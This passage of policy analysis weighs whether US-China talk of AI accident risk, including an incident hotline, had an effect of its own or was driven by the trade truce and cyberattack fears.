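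Talk of accidents since 2023 may have shielded a small area of cooperation from the rivalry. The strongest evidence is that the AI dialogue survived the American order against Chinese AI, the sanctions and the chip rule, although smaller shocks had sometimes ended other talks. But the trade truce could explain this equally well. Xi wanted calm before the 2027 congress and Trump wanted trade deals, so both had reasons to keep all their meetings going. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip curbs to test the limits of this détente. So far the cooperation has also produced little more than promises and plans.

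A more cynical interpretation is that talk of safety provides cover for the race. A promise that people, rather than AI, will start major operations addresses the use of AI that the public dislikes most, while leaving both militaries free to build almost any weapon. This explanation fits Beijing better than Washington. Xi can call for human control, and appear more responsible than Trump, without publishing any rule that binds the PLA. Trump needs cover less, since he says openly that he opposes guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. To show that the promises work as cover, critics would need examples of governments or legislators who dropped a demand for stricter limits because of them.

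Talk of accidents may also have had no effect of its own. The immediate reason for the 2026 dialogue was Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks, economic officials prepared the summits, and the clearest promises repeated existing policies. For weapons, this interpretation best fits the public record. The Pentagon has sped up its adoption of AI, and there is no sign that either military has delayed a weapon, changed its testing or moved money because of a danger it shares with its rival. Some effects would be hard to see, however, because an admiral who ordered another month of tests would probably not announce it, and nobody can count the accidents those tests prevented.

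The incident channel is harder to attribute to other causes. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a hotline for autonomous incidents in 2021, long before Mythos, and the channel resembles their proposal. Officials might have reached the same idea from their worries about hackers, but the earlier proposals gave them a model. If the channel survived a serious break in relations, that would be good evidence that accident risk has an independent effect. While the truce lasts, it is impossible to tell how much of the channel's protection comes from a shared fear of accidents and how much from trade interests such as soybeans, tariffs and aircraft orders.
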